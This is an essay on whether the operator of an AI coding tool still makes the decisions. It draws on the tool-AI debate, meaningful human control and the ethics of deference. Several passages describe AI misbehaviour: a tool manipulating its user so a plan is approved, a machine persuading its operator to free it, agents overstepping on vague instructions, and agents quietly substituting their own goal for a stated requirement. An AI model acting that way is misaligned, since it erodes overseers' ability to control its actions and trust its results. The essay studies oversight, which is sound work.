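# Whether the Human Operating a Powerful AI Tool Remains the Effective Decision-Maker

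## The question and where it comes from

One proposal for keeping powerful AI safe is to keep it a tool. The machine produces plans, text or software, and a person decides what to do with them. This is attractive because nobody has to build a machine with good values, as long as a person with acceptable values stays in charge. But the proposal depends on that person actually making the decisions, which becomes doubtful once the tool produces more work, or better work, than they can check.

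In an imaginary but ordinary case, a developer at an online shop asks an AI system to replace the shop's refund software. Some hours later the system returns a change of about twelve thousand lines. The developer reads the one-page summary, sees that the automated tests pass, and approves the change. When a customer sends two refund requests for the same order with different amounts, the new code pays the smaller one. Her instructions did not cover this case, the summary leaves it out, and she has never thought about it. The shop applies this rule from the next morning, which raises the question of who decided on it.

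One natural answer is that the developer decided on the refund rule, since she chose the goal, could have refused, and will be held to the approval by her employer. An equally natural answer is that she can't have decided on it, even though she approved it, because she never exercised any judgment about it. The case gets harder if the rule is a good one. Suppose she knows from long experience that the system writes better refund code than she does. Then approving the code without reading further may be her most sensible option, and she could fairly call it a decision to trust this system with this job. That would be deference, which means adopting an adviser's judgment because it is the adviser's, without assessing the reasons behind it. Serious thinkers disagree about whether someone who defers has decided.

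### The terms

An AI model is a trained mathematical function that only computes an output from text or other data. An AI agent is a model running inside a program that executes the commands the model writes, feeds back the results, and repeats this until the task ends. Many coding agents can pause to show a permission prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse a particular action, such as deleting a file. Code review is an older practice in which one programmer reads another's change before it is added to the shared software. Someone who works with a coding agent becomes the reviewer of code that nobody on their team wrote.

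The developer is the operator, the person who instructs the tool and has the formal right to accept, change or reject its output. The effective decision-maker is the party whose judgment settles the outcome, whether or not that party signs off. People disagree about what it takes for a judgment to settle an outcome, but the difference between the two roles is easy to see in the refund case.

The operator is less likely to remain the effective decision-maker as two quantities grow. The delegated chunk is the amount of work the tool does between two points at which a human can judge it. Here the chunk was twelve thousand lines, but it might have been thirty if the agent had stopped after every function. The verification gap is the difference between what the tool produces and what the operator can check with the time and skill available. Passing tests narrow that gap less than they seem to,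 because a test covers only a situation that somebody thought of, and if the agent also wrote the tests, they reflect the same interpretation of the task as the code.

Ratification means approving an output without having judged its merits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it, even when it is wrong. The two often occur together but are different problems. If the developer could have found the refund rule in two minutes but did not look because the agent is usually right, that is automation bias. If finding it would have taken a week and she had an hour, she could only ratify or refuse, however alert she was. A reminder to be careful might help in the first case but not in the second.

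Engineers and lawyers also speak of a human in the loop, meaning that an action needs a human's approval, and a human on the loop, meaning that it proceeds unless a human stops it. The developer was in the loop for the release of the new code. While the agent was writing it, she was on the loop at most, and she probably wasn't watching. She could have been in either position without thinking about the code.

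The amount of work that agents can take on between check-ins has grown quickly. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Its estimate was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR warns that its current tasks cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours, and most people would want a success rate well above 50% before they stopped checking the work.

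### Suits, bicycles and pilots

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is central to much of the current debate over using AI to extend people instead of replacing them. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he looked for a future with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in, and rejected the two best-known candidates. In the first, benevolent machines run everything and humans are their pets. In the second, humans give the orders, as the crew of a Star Trek ship does to its computer. He expected this arrangement to collapse because the human would be less intelligent and know less than the machine, and rivals who gave their AI more autonomy would win. The machine could also probably persuade the human to free it, much as an adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could talk the child into signing a release. This is an argument against the plain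 version of the tool proposal, though Buterin would like some version of it to work.

His alternative was to connect the tool more closely to the mind. He argued that unless a world government could stop every small group with a few graphics chips, someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and humans using tools by hand could not compete with it. Brain-computer interfaces would come first, cutting the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, followed perhaps by biological enhancement or the uploading of minds. He also gave a safety reason that applies to much simpler tools. If people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, so a plan that nobody wanted is less likely.

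In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin described a choice between AI superintelligence and human superintelligence. He thought that some form of superintelligence would run the world because it would be so much more powerful than ordinary intelligence, and that only the human form would leave people with any agency.

In January 2025, Buterin wrote in a post carried by BlockTempo (2025), a Chinese-language cryptocurrency news site, that AI done right is "mecha suits for the human mind" and that AI done wrong creates independent, self-replicating intelligent life. (A mecha is a giant robot in Japanese comics and films, usually with a human pilot inside.) He wrote that creating such life without also building the mecha suits would risk permanent human disempowerment. Asked whether designers should avoid agents altogether, he answered that "agent" sometimes means an AI that makes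 complex plans and runs for days without a human, but more often means a chatbot in place of menus and buttons, and he fully supported the chatbot. BlockTempo also reported that he had defined superintelligence a few weeks earlier as the point at which having a human in the loop adds no value. He said chess programs had reached that point only within the previous decade.

By 2026 Buterin was objecting to the distance between human and machine itself. A developer who goes by Sigil had described an agent built to earn its own money, improve itself and make copies. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), Buterin replied that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world. He thought it produces slop for now and will raise the risk of an irreversible outcome once AI is powerful enough to be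 dangerous. Feedback distance is close to what the delegated chunk measures. A month later, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) asked for AI that is a bicycle for the mind rather than a car whose owner falls asleep inside. He wanted users to settle in advance which actions an agent may take alone and which need confirmation from a human, or "possibly even" from an independent model. That last suggestion is sensible engineering, but it weakens his case for keeping humans involved. A second model's approval may well make the refund code safer, but it doesn't increase the developer's share in deciding what the code does.

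The comparison between an AI tool and a mecha suit fails when the suit chooses the moves, because the suit is then the pilot. A mecha multiplies the strength of someone who is already deciding where to step. The developer supplied a destination and the agent chose every step, so she was closer to a passenger. A faster connection between human and AI does not obviously help. If the suit must respond to an opponent a thousand times faster than its wearer can, it has to move before she has formed an intention, based on a prediction of what she would have wanted. Perhaps very good predictions are enough, but then the case for the suit depends on their quality, and a well-behaved autonomous agent could make equally good ones.

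Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, argued that the competitive pressures that force people to adopt AI would later force them to drop the human. He compared this to flying from New York to London, where a machine built around a bird that still did some of the work would be slower than a machine alone, because the bird would get in the way. He also thought brain-computer interfaces would arrive too late, since dangerous AI without any human in it might be five or ten years off. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify but intelligence is not. He said that success in the world is often political and social, which humans evolved for, and that developers already build AI "around a bird" by training it on human writing. He conceded that this might hold only in the short term.

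Wiblin's analogy counts more against Buterin's hope that people will keep contributing skill than against his hope that they will keep making the decisions. A passenger adds nothing to an aeroplane's speed but still picks the destination. Similarly, a person could contribute no skill to a piece of work and still decide what it is for. They could lose even that role if consulting them took too long, or if they couldn't tell whether the result was what they had asked for, like a passenger who can't tell London from Lisbon on arrival. The developer arguably has this second problem with her refund rule.

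### The argument over tool AI

Most of these arguments first appeared in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a small organisation working on the dangers of advanced AI. His review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), criticised the institute for ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a user, including what the action is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one "for me to consider, use and export or discard as I wish". He argued that such a program has no wants and therefore no reason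 to deceive anyone. Where the calculation is a separate step in the code, programmers can leave out the execution step.

By that standard, the developer's agent is at least partly a tool. It ran many commands as it worked, but she decided whether to release the result and could have discarded all of it. A map meets the standard more easily, because a driver can see at a glance that the route crosses a bridge she knows is closed.

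Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in his reply later that year that the difficulty lies in the display step. If Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full explanation is a search tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. This is what the report calls the verification gap. Requiring the tool to give only plans that its user can understand creates another problem, because the search then takes the user's reactions into account, and a plan can score well by manipulating the user. Yudkowsky also remarked that he had tried to say precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion and had not got far, so his reply leaves open what approval achieves when the user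 cannot check the suggestion.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, later added the argument that there is pressure to turn tools into agents. A tool that waits for a person is slower than an agent that doesn't, so in trading or war the side with the tool loses. Agents should also be more intelligent, because choosing which data to gather, which experiment to run and what to compute next is a kind of acting, and a system that does it well learns more. Even someone who wanted only good answers would then get better ones from an agent. Karnofsky had foreseen the race for power, and thought that people reckless enough to release an agent for advantage would ignore safety theory anyway. He had less to say about ordinary customers who tire of prompts asking for their approval. He did describe, with approval, how a tool could be given more autonomy in collecting data as its makers dropped particular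 steps of human review that had proved reliable. Dropping each step this way is prudent, but if it continues long enough, no human review remains.

Later software has partly supported both sides. Language models reached the public as chatbots that only displayed text, much as Karnofsky had predicted. Companies then connected the same sort of model to programs that carry out its commands. Karnofsky was right that execution is a separable step, and many coding agents have a setting that lets the user choose which commands need approval. Branwen was right that people would want to require less approval. Neither argument settles whether the user is still the effective decision-maker when the setting stays at its most cautious and the user approves everything, which was roughly the developer's situation.

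### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish which facts about the developer matter, for instance whether it is enough that she could have refused, but not how often people in her position do refuse. Formal models, many of them from economics, are used to work out when someone with the right to overrule will stop using it in practice. Their conclusions follow strictly from assumptions about how much effort checking takes and how closely the two parties' goals match, so they are only as reliable as those assumptions. Scales of automation classify systems by which parts of a task the machine does. They are useful for comparing designs, but two developers with the same agent and the same settings get the same rating even if only one of them reads the code.

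A controlled experiment is the only setting where a researcher can plant an error like the refund rule, vary one condition, and count who catches it. But the conditions are artificial, with short tasks, low stakes, participants who have no customers to answer to, and AI models that are often out of date by publication. Usage records cover real work in enormous numbers and show when people approved, interrupted or took over, but a fast approval looks the same in a log whether the person had read everything or nothing. Researchers can ask about that directly in surveys, though people are bad at judging what influenced them, and someone with automation bias is unlikely to report it.

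Field studies and case reports show what happens when a caseworker, an officer or a lawyer has a queue to clear and a superior to satisfy. Many of the cases became public because something went wrong, so they are good evidence of how a human check fails but almost no evidence of how often it does. Court rulings are less straightforward evidence. A judge has to rule on whether a human made the decision, and the ruling binds the parties, but it depends on what a particular statute counts as a decision. For some legal purposes, the developer's click on "approve" would be enough.

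## What it takes to be the one who decides

When the developer clicks "approve," she has the final say over the refund code, and her employer may treat that as a decision about everything in it. People who argue about whether she really decided on the refund rule are often applying different tests, of which four are common. One test is whether the person has the final say. Another is whether they make a difference, meaning that the outcome would have been different if they had judged differently. Many people ask whether the person understands the reasons and consequences well enough to own the choice. Some are satisfied if the person sets the goals and leaves the means to someone or something else.

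Someone ordering a sandwich passes all four at once. Delegation pulls the tests apart, and it did so long before AI.

### The final say

Anyone can easily check who had the final say by looking up who signed. When it is clear who has the final say, an organisation knows whom to ask before acting and whom to hold to account afterwards. A right of refusal can also have effects when nobody uses it, since officials draft more carefully for a minister who is known to send papers back.

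Suppose a minister signs forty papers in half an hour, and one of them sets the closing date of a grant scheme for farmers. Civil servants chose the date, and the minister would have to ask them why they chose it. Most people would say that the civil servants made the decision and the minister ratified it, even though the date has no force without the minister's signature.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a general reason to doubt that having the final say makes someone the effective decision-maker. A person may be able to influence part of a process yet lack the information or options to influence the parts that matter most. The paper's extreme case, taken from the debate over autonomous weapons, is a person whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

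### Making a difference

The minister's judgment seems to make no difference because any other minister would have signed the same date. A patient's judgment does make a difference when she agrees to a hip replacement. She couldn't perform the operation, but it would not have happened if she had refused, and a more cautious patient might well have refused.

For the developer, the phrase "had she judged otherwise" can be read in two ways. If she had noticed the refund rule and disliked it, she would have had it changed, so in that sense the outcome depended on her. But she formed no judgment about the rule, and a colleague with the opposite view of refunds, equally unaware of it, would have approved the same code. Swapping one person for another is the more useful version of the test because it shows whether anyone's actual views influenced the outcome, and the developer fails it, as the minister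 does.

Even so, a person can be the one who decides without making a difference to the outcome. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and if it is anything else, he will step in with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been if Black had not existed. Frankfurt added in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does would work equally well in the example.

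Suppose a developer is reviewing code that sets a shop's refund rule. Unknown to her, the shop's release system will publish the code within the hour whatever she clicks. She reads all of it, agrees with the rule and approves. Refusing would not have stopped the release, but it would be odd to deny that she made up her mind about the rule and acted on it.

A common reply to Frankfurt is that Black must be reacting to some prior sign, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have avoided giving the sign, so he did have an alternative. The course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this reply the flicker of freedom. It may rescue the principle about responsibility, but it doesn't rescue the difference test, because the alternative only affects whether Black intervenes, and the action is the same either way.

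Frankfurt argued that a fact that does not help explain why someone acted should carry no weight in judging them for it. He was writing about the inability to do otherwise, but his reasoning also counts against giving much weight to an ability that nobody used. The developer's power to refuse does not explain why the code pays the smaller sum. She may still be to blame for not looking, just as a night watchman who falls asleep is to blame for a burglary going unnoticed, though nobody thinks he decided on the burglary.

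### Understanding

The developer failed this test because she didn't understand what she was approving. The patient's understanding might be enough. She can't follow the surgical technique, but she knows that her hip should hurt less, that recovery will take months and that some operations go wrong. If the surgeon had concealed that the implant was experimental, we would hesitate to say that she had decided to have it. A person can therefore pass the test while knowing very little about how the work gets done, as long as she understands the reasons and consequences that matter to the choice.

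In software, being the one who decides can't reasonably require reading all the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, and 140 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About half of all respondents said they concentrated on understanding the approach behind a change, which is closer to what the patient does.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare business platform that coding agents wrote for an operator with no formal training in software. The platform includes scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The operator described each feature, approved or revised the proposed approach, and tried the result in a private copy of the system. Separate agents reviewed the code, and nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval. She knew what she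 was approving when it was a page she could try, but she had to rely on reports from other software to know whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished.

That software was often misleading. Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had occurred but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. The operator responded intelligently by distrusting tests that merely passed and having faults recreated on purpose to see whether the tests would fail. According to Ferris and Bonilla, she did not need to reconstruct every choice in the code, but she did need to know what each check had measured and what claim the result could support.

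This is a single case, observed after the fact, and its workflow may not have reduced defects. But the case makes the understanding test more demanding than it first looks, because the developer at the shop knew that her tests had passed but not which situations they covered.

### Whether any human is in control

Meaningful human control began as a demand about weapons, but its supporters disagreed about what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a theory with two conditions that they consider necessary. They drew on an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They applied this account to a whole system of people and machines instead of a single mind.

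The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. A system can give correct results without meeting this condition. For example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies correctly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

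For the developer, the condition depends on what the code would have done if her priorities had been different. Suppose she had preferred overpaying now and then to arguing with customers. If the agent would then have written a different rule, the code tracks her reasons. But neither her instructions nor her summary of the job mentioned this trade-off, so the agent would probably have written the same rule. In that case tracking fails, even if the rule is the one she would have chosen. The agent may instead have taken the rule from a company policy it found in the old code. Then the system tracks the reasons of whoever wrote the policy, which the theory allows because the relevant reasons can belong to designers, legislators or others along the chain.

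The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The developer knows that she is responsible for what she approves. Whether she understands the system well enough depends on what she knows about coding agents, in particular whether she knows that they can fill a gap in their instructions without mentioning it. If she doesn't, her case resembles one that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander will take care of them, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one in that case meets the tracing condition, because no one has both the understanding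 and the sense of responsibility.

We can also trace responsibility to an earlier choice, as when we blame a drunk driver for having started to drink. If the developer knowingly let the agent run for hours and left herself one hour to review the result, she may be responsible for putting herself in that position, but that is not the same as having chosen the refund rule.

*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which applies tracing to people who use AI in ethics research, offers a stricter reading, on which the person must have understood what the tool produced and endorse it as their own. The developer does not meet this standard for the refund rule. If a human colleague had written the rule, she might have relied on his understanding, and she could have asked him about it later. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that an agent's session ends and leaves no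 colleague to ask.

A system can meet both conditions without its operator making the decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that control always requires a person to make a decision close to the moment of action, and they leave open the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon could one day be under meaningful human control. Their standard is reasonable for safety, but it requires only that some human be in control, so a system could meet it even if its operator had no role at all.

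### Setting the ends

The remaining test is whether the operator sets the goal. A driver who enters her home address and follows the navigation has decided to go home, even though she doesn't know why the app chose that route and seldom needs to. If setting the goal is enough, an operator could remain the decision-maker however capable the tool became, which makes this the most reassuring test for anyone who wants AI to stay a tool.

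Telling a self-driving car to go "home" leaves open how it should get there. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the contrast between proximal reasons, such as a reason to brake now, and distal ones, such as the plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A car can brake, merge and give way perfectly and still fail to follow that plan. In a sense its owner set the end, but the car decided how much risk to take in reaching it.

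Sometimes the choice of means settles nearly everything at stake. A hospital manager asks an AI tool for a rota that shares sixty night shifts fairly among ten full-time and ten half-time nurses. If fair means the same number for everyone, each nurse works three nights. If it means in proportion to contracted hours, full-timers work four and half-timers two. By choosing a formula, the tool decides which of these counts as fair, and that is what the nurses will argue about. The manager might say that she set the goal and left only the arithmetic to the tool, but her instruction excluded almost no rota that anyone would have argued for.

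Coding agents fill such gaps. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent set-ups on 69 families of system-administration tasks, varying how clear the instructions were while keeping the safe action fixed. When instructions were vague, the agents systematically overstepped. They acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was ambiguous, and cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

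More precise goals would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which an agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The agent may have drawn conclusions while working that make the requirement look satisfied. In such cases, the agent replaces a goal that the operator did specify.

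People also discover some of their ends by looking at the means. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested a program that listed an agent's decisions for its user while the agent worked. One participant found "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Another, who was making a restaurant video, thought a suggestion missed the point, but reading it prompted the idea of closing on the restaurant's logo. A designer without a coding background thought questions about an algorithm were irrelevant to her because she had deliberately left that layer to the agent. Her attitude is sensible and probably the best defence of the ends test, since leaving a kind of choice to someone else can itself be a choice. That defence works less well where people don't know the choice exists, as with the manager who never realised that fairness had two meanings and so did not hand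 the question over.

The obvious reply is that every executive's goals are incomplete too. On the view of management associated with Peter Drucker, a manager sets goals and constraints beforehand and assesses the results afterwards, without intervening in between. If incomplete goals meant that someone else decided, chief executives would hardly ever decide anything.

Baum and colleagues answer that people who delegate to other people rely on things the goals leave out. A subordinate picks up the organisation's values over years of working there, and the manager can ask whether he understands why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. An AI agent hasn't spent years working there, and a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. They conclude that the operator has to write these wider reasons down in advance, in a form the agent can follow and the operator can inspect.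 I think they underestimate how much common sense a model can pick up from human writing, but they are right that general common sense about refunds doesn't include what this shop's owner would want.

The other half of Drucker's method, assessing results afterwards, is a bigger problem because it requires being able to tell good results from bad ones. A chief executive usually learns within a few quarters if a division is losing money. The developer may not learn that her refund rule underpays customers until one complains, and customers who don't notice won't complain.

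The executive reply also proves less than it seems to. We often say that the civil servants, not the minister, decided on the closing date, and this doesn't sound paradoxical, because executives decide some things and their staff decide others. So the ends test gives a sensible answer if we apply it to one question at a time: a person has decided whatever her goal rules in or out, and someone or something else has decided the rest. The developer therefore decided that the shop would have new refund software, but not what the software does with two refund requests for one order, unless [deferring to a better judge](#) counts as deciding.

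### One agent made of two

Buterin's mecha suit reflects the hope that a person and a tool can become a single thing. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives a serious philosophical defence of that idea. Its example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. The paper argues that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. On this view, part of Otto's mind is in the notebook, and Otto himself is a combination of a body and outside resources.

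If the coding agent were part of the developer in this way, it would make no sense to ask whether she or the tool chose the refund rule. The rule would be hers, much as a habit is hers even when she isn't thinking about it.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He consults the notebook constantly, can easily get at the information, automatically endorses what he finds, and consciously endorsed it in the past. A developer who uses an agent all day might have the first three, but she lacks the fourth because the refund rule never passed through her mind. Clark and Chalmers say it is arguable whether belief requires the fourth feature, and they allow that a person's beliefs might be partly embodied in a secretary or an accountant. The rule could therefore still be one of her beliefs even though she never consciously endorsed it.

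The condition of automatic endorsement causes more trouble. Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes have argued that language models which retrieve stored documents are converging with the extended mind, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The paper objects that automatic endorsement is the main way human-AI teams fail, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Under the original conditions, a developer who stopped checking her tool's output would come closer to being one agent with it and so have a better claim to have decided, which is awkward for anyone who wants the human to stay in charge.

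*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that philosophers have also disputed from the start whether being closely coupled to a tool makes it part of the mind. Otto's notebook contains what Otto put there, while a company can replace the model behind a coding agent overnight. If the model were part of the developer's mind, and the new one were more likely to pay the larger refund, she would have changed her mind without knowing it. The safety proposal relied on the human's values governing what the machine does, but calling the pair one agent does not settle whose values govern the pair.

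The table applies the four tests to each case. In the developer's case the decision is about the refund rule, and in the minister's it is about the closing date.

| Case | Has the final say | Makes a difference | Understands | Sets the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister signing papers | Yes | No, another minister would have signed the same date | No | Only the policy behind the grant |
| Patient consenting to surgery | Yes | Yes | The consequences, but not the technique | Yes |
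| Driver following navigation | Yes, at every junction | On the destination, seldom on the route | Where she is going, but not why this way | Yes, though "home" leaves the risk open |
| Frankfurt's Jones | No, Black would override him | No | Yes, he acts for his own reasons | Yes |
| Operator of the healthcare platform | Yes | On features she could try out | Visible behaviour, but not backups or audits | Yes |
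| Developer and the refund rule | Yes | Only if she had noticed the rule | No | Only in outline |

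## Whether deferring to an adviser one cannot check is still deciding

The developer could say that she decided, because she chose to rely on a system that writes better refund code than she does. That defence assumes that it was reasonable to rely on an adviser she couldn't check, and that relying on one counts as deciding. Philosophers have written far more about the first assumption, but their arguments bear on both.

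### Why it is often rational to defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with the many things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He argued that such a belief is rational if the believer has good reason to think somebody else has the evidence. He added that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

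Hardwig argued that a patient can raise a devastating objection to a diagnosis, but only someone with medical training can tell whether it is devastating. She has to let the doctor judge it, and she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. The main exceptions concern the doctor's honesty. She can reasonably refuse to defer if the doctor has a stake in the answer, is hiding a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig noted that these suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another doctor, who can test an argument whatever the motives behind it.

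Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. Many of them could not have said how a given number in the paper was reached, but it would be odd to deny that they decided to publish it. Hardwig thought a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the physics case that person is some member of the team, but with the refund code, the developer's chain ends with the agent, and no colleague can vouch for the agent's grounds.

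### What treating someone as an expert involves

Philosophers often state deference as a rule about credence, which is a person's degree of confidence in a claim. If the weather forecaster's credence in rain is 60%, mine should be 60% too. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes the general rule like this:

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Here P is my set of credences, P′ is the adviser's, and H is any claim in the adviser's field. Elga calls an adviser I follow in this way an expert. I accept that she has all my information and more, and I accept how she reasons from it.

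Sometimes I know something that my adviser doesn't. In Elga's example, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that I have been seeding the clouds. I should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, which might be 70%. Elga calls an adviser I follow in this way a guru, and the rule becomes P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X), where X is my extra information. I still rely entirely on her judgment, but I apply it to a fact that only I have.

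The developer is closer to the guru case. She may know that most of the shop's customers are elderly and rarely complain, which nobody told the agent. She can type this in and run the job again, whereas with a forecaster she would have to guess what the adviser would conclude from the extra fact. An operator can easily keep some influence over the result this way, without reading any code. But she has to realise that the fact is relevant, and she had no prompt to think about her customers' habits because the question of double refunds never came up.

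Elga thought complete deference was rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain that an adviser is perfect. Rejecting absurd advice is a valuable safeguard, but it works only when the layperson has some idea of what a sane answer looks like. It wouldn't catch a rule that pays the smaller of two refunds, for example, because that rule looks sane.

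*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, that good advisers are often unsure how good they are. An adviser might be 80% confident that she is the person whose opinions I should follow. If I suppose that she is, then under that supposition I must be 100% confident of it. But the expert rule requires me to copy her 80%. So the rule is inconsistent for any adviser with doubts about herself.

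A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the supposed expert always gives 80% to the false one. If I know this and split my own confidence evenly, I will lose every bet I let her place for me. The repaired rule still counts me as deferring correctly, because learning her own opinions would reveal the right answer to her and correct her mistake.

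Dorst and colleagues propose that I defer to someone when I would rather base any decision on their opinions than on my own. They compare this to wanting to give the person "power of attorney". They prove that I defer to someone in this sense exactly when I expect their estimates to be more accurate than mine on every reasonable measure of accuracy. I can also defer on only one subject, trusting a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

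The developer's position partly resembles that of someone who signs a power of attorney. Signing is a decision, but if her solicitor then sells her house for too little, the solicitor set the price. Under the definition, a person who defers also leaves only opinions to the adviser and keeps her own goals. The developer would be deferring in this sense if she asked the agent how often customers send two requests for the same order and then chose the rule herself. When the agent chose the rule, it also decided how much underpaying a customer matters compared with overpaying one.

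### When the adviser's word replaces one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when one person should obey another. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if a person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying its directives than by acting on his own judgment. The directives then replace those reasons rather than adding to them. Raz's model was an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute give the arbitrator their arguments and agree to accept the ruling. If one of them later weighed the ruling against the original arguments, he would be counting the arguments twice, since the ruling already rests on them. They can still form their own view of the ruling, as long as they don't act on it.

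In 2012, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief. She argued that if I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons for and against the claim. Philosophers call this view preemption, and the main argument for it concerns track records. Suppose an adviser answers a thousand yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A user who overrides twenty answers at random will on average fix one error and introduce nineteen. Overriding twenty answers helps only if the adviser is wrong on more than ten of them, so a user with no ability to pick out its mistakes does best by never overriding it.

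The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected that preemption leaves people unable to escape a bad authority. If a cult leader's word replaces all my own reasons, I can't notice when he tells me something absurd or monstrous. A defender of preemption can reply that I stop using my reasons to judge the particular claim but may still use them to judge whether he is an authority. Elga's eggplant example works this way, because the forecast is a reason to doubt the forecaster.

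This reply works when mistakes are easy to see. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds a long column of whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, the mistake is clear, though it may be tiny. A total that is wrong by thousands may look normal until somebody redoes the sum. The cult leader's worst claims are clear mistakes to an outsider. The refund rule, if it is a mistake, could cost the shop's customers a lot of money without being a clear mistake.

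Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" but rejects preemption for them. The idea of such authorities, which draws partly on work by the philosopher Rico Hauswald, requires superior reliability but not beliefs or an intention to communicate. Lange thinks the objections to preemption are stronger with AI because users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and because AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that people show when they are out of their depth. This last point is too strong for language models, which often express doubt. A fairer question is whether they express more doubt when they are wrong.

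Lange's alternative is to treat the AI's output as one reason among the user's own. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system was validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

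Otherwise the user defers. Lange argues that this would preserve people's skills and give a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics, since an engaged human makes the final belief more accurate.

This is sensible advice for a radiologist who has studied a scan before seeing the AI's reading, but it helps the developer very little because she has no reasons of her own about the refund rule. For her, adding the agent's output to her reasons has the same result as replacing her reasons with it. She could learn where the agent has been validated, which errors it repeats or whether a rival disagrees only from evidence about the agent, and she would need the same kind of evidence if she accepted preemption.

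### Choosing an adviser without being able to check the advice

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson with no confident opinions in a field can decide which of two people to trust when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. He lists five sources of evidence that might justify trusting one over the other: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

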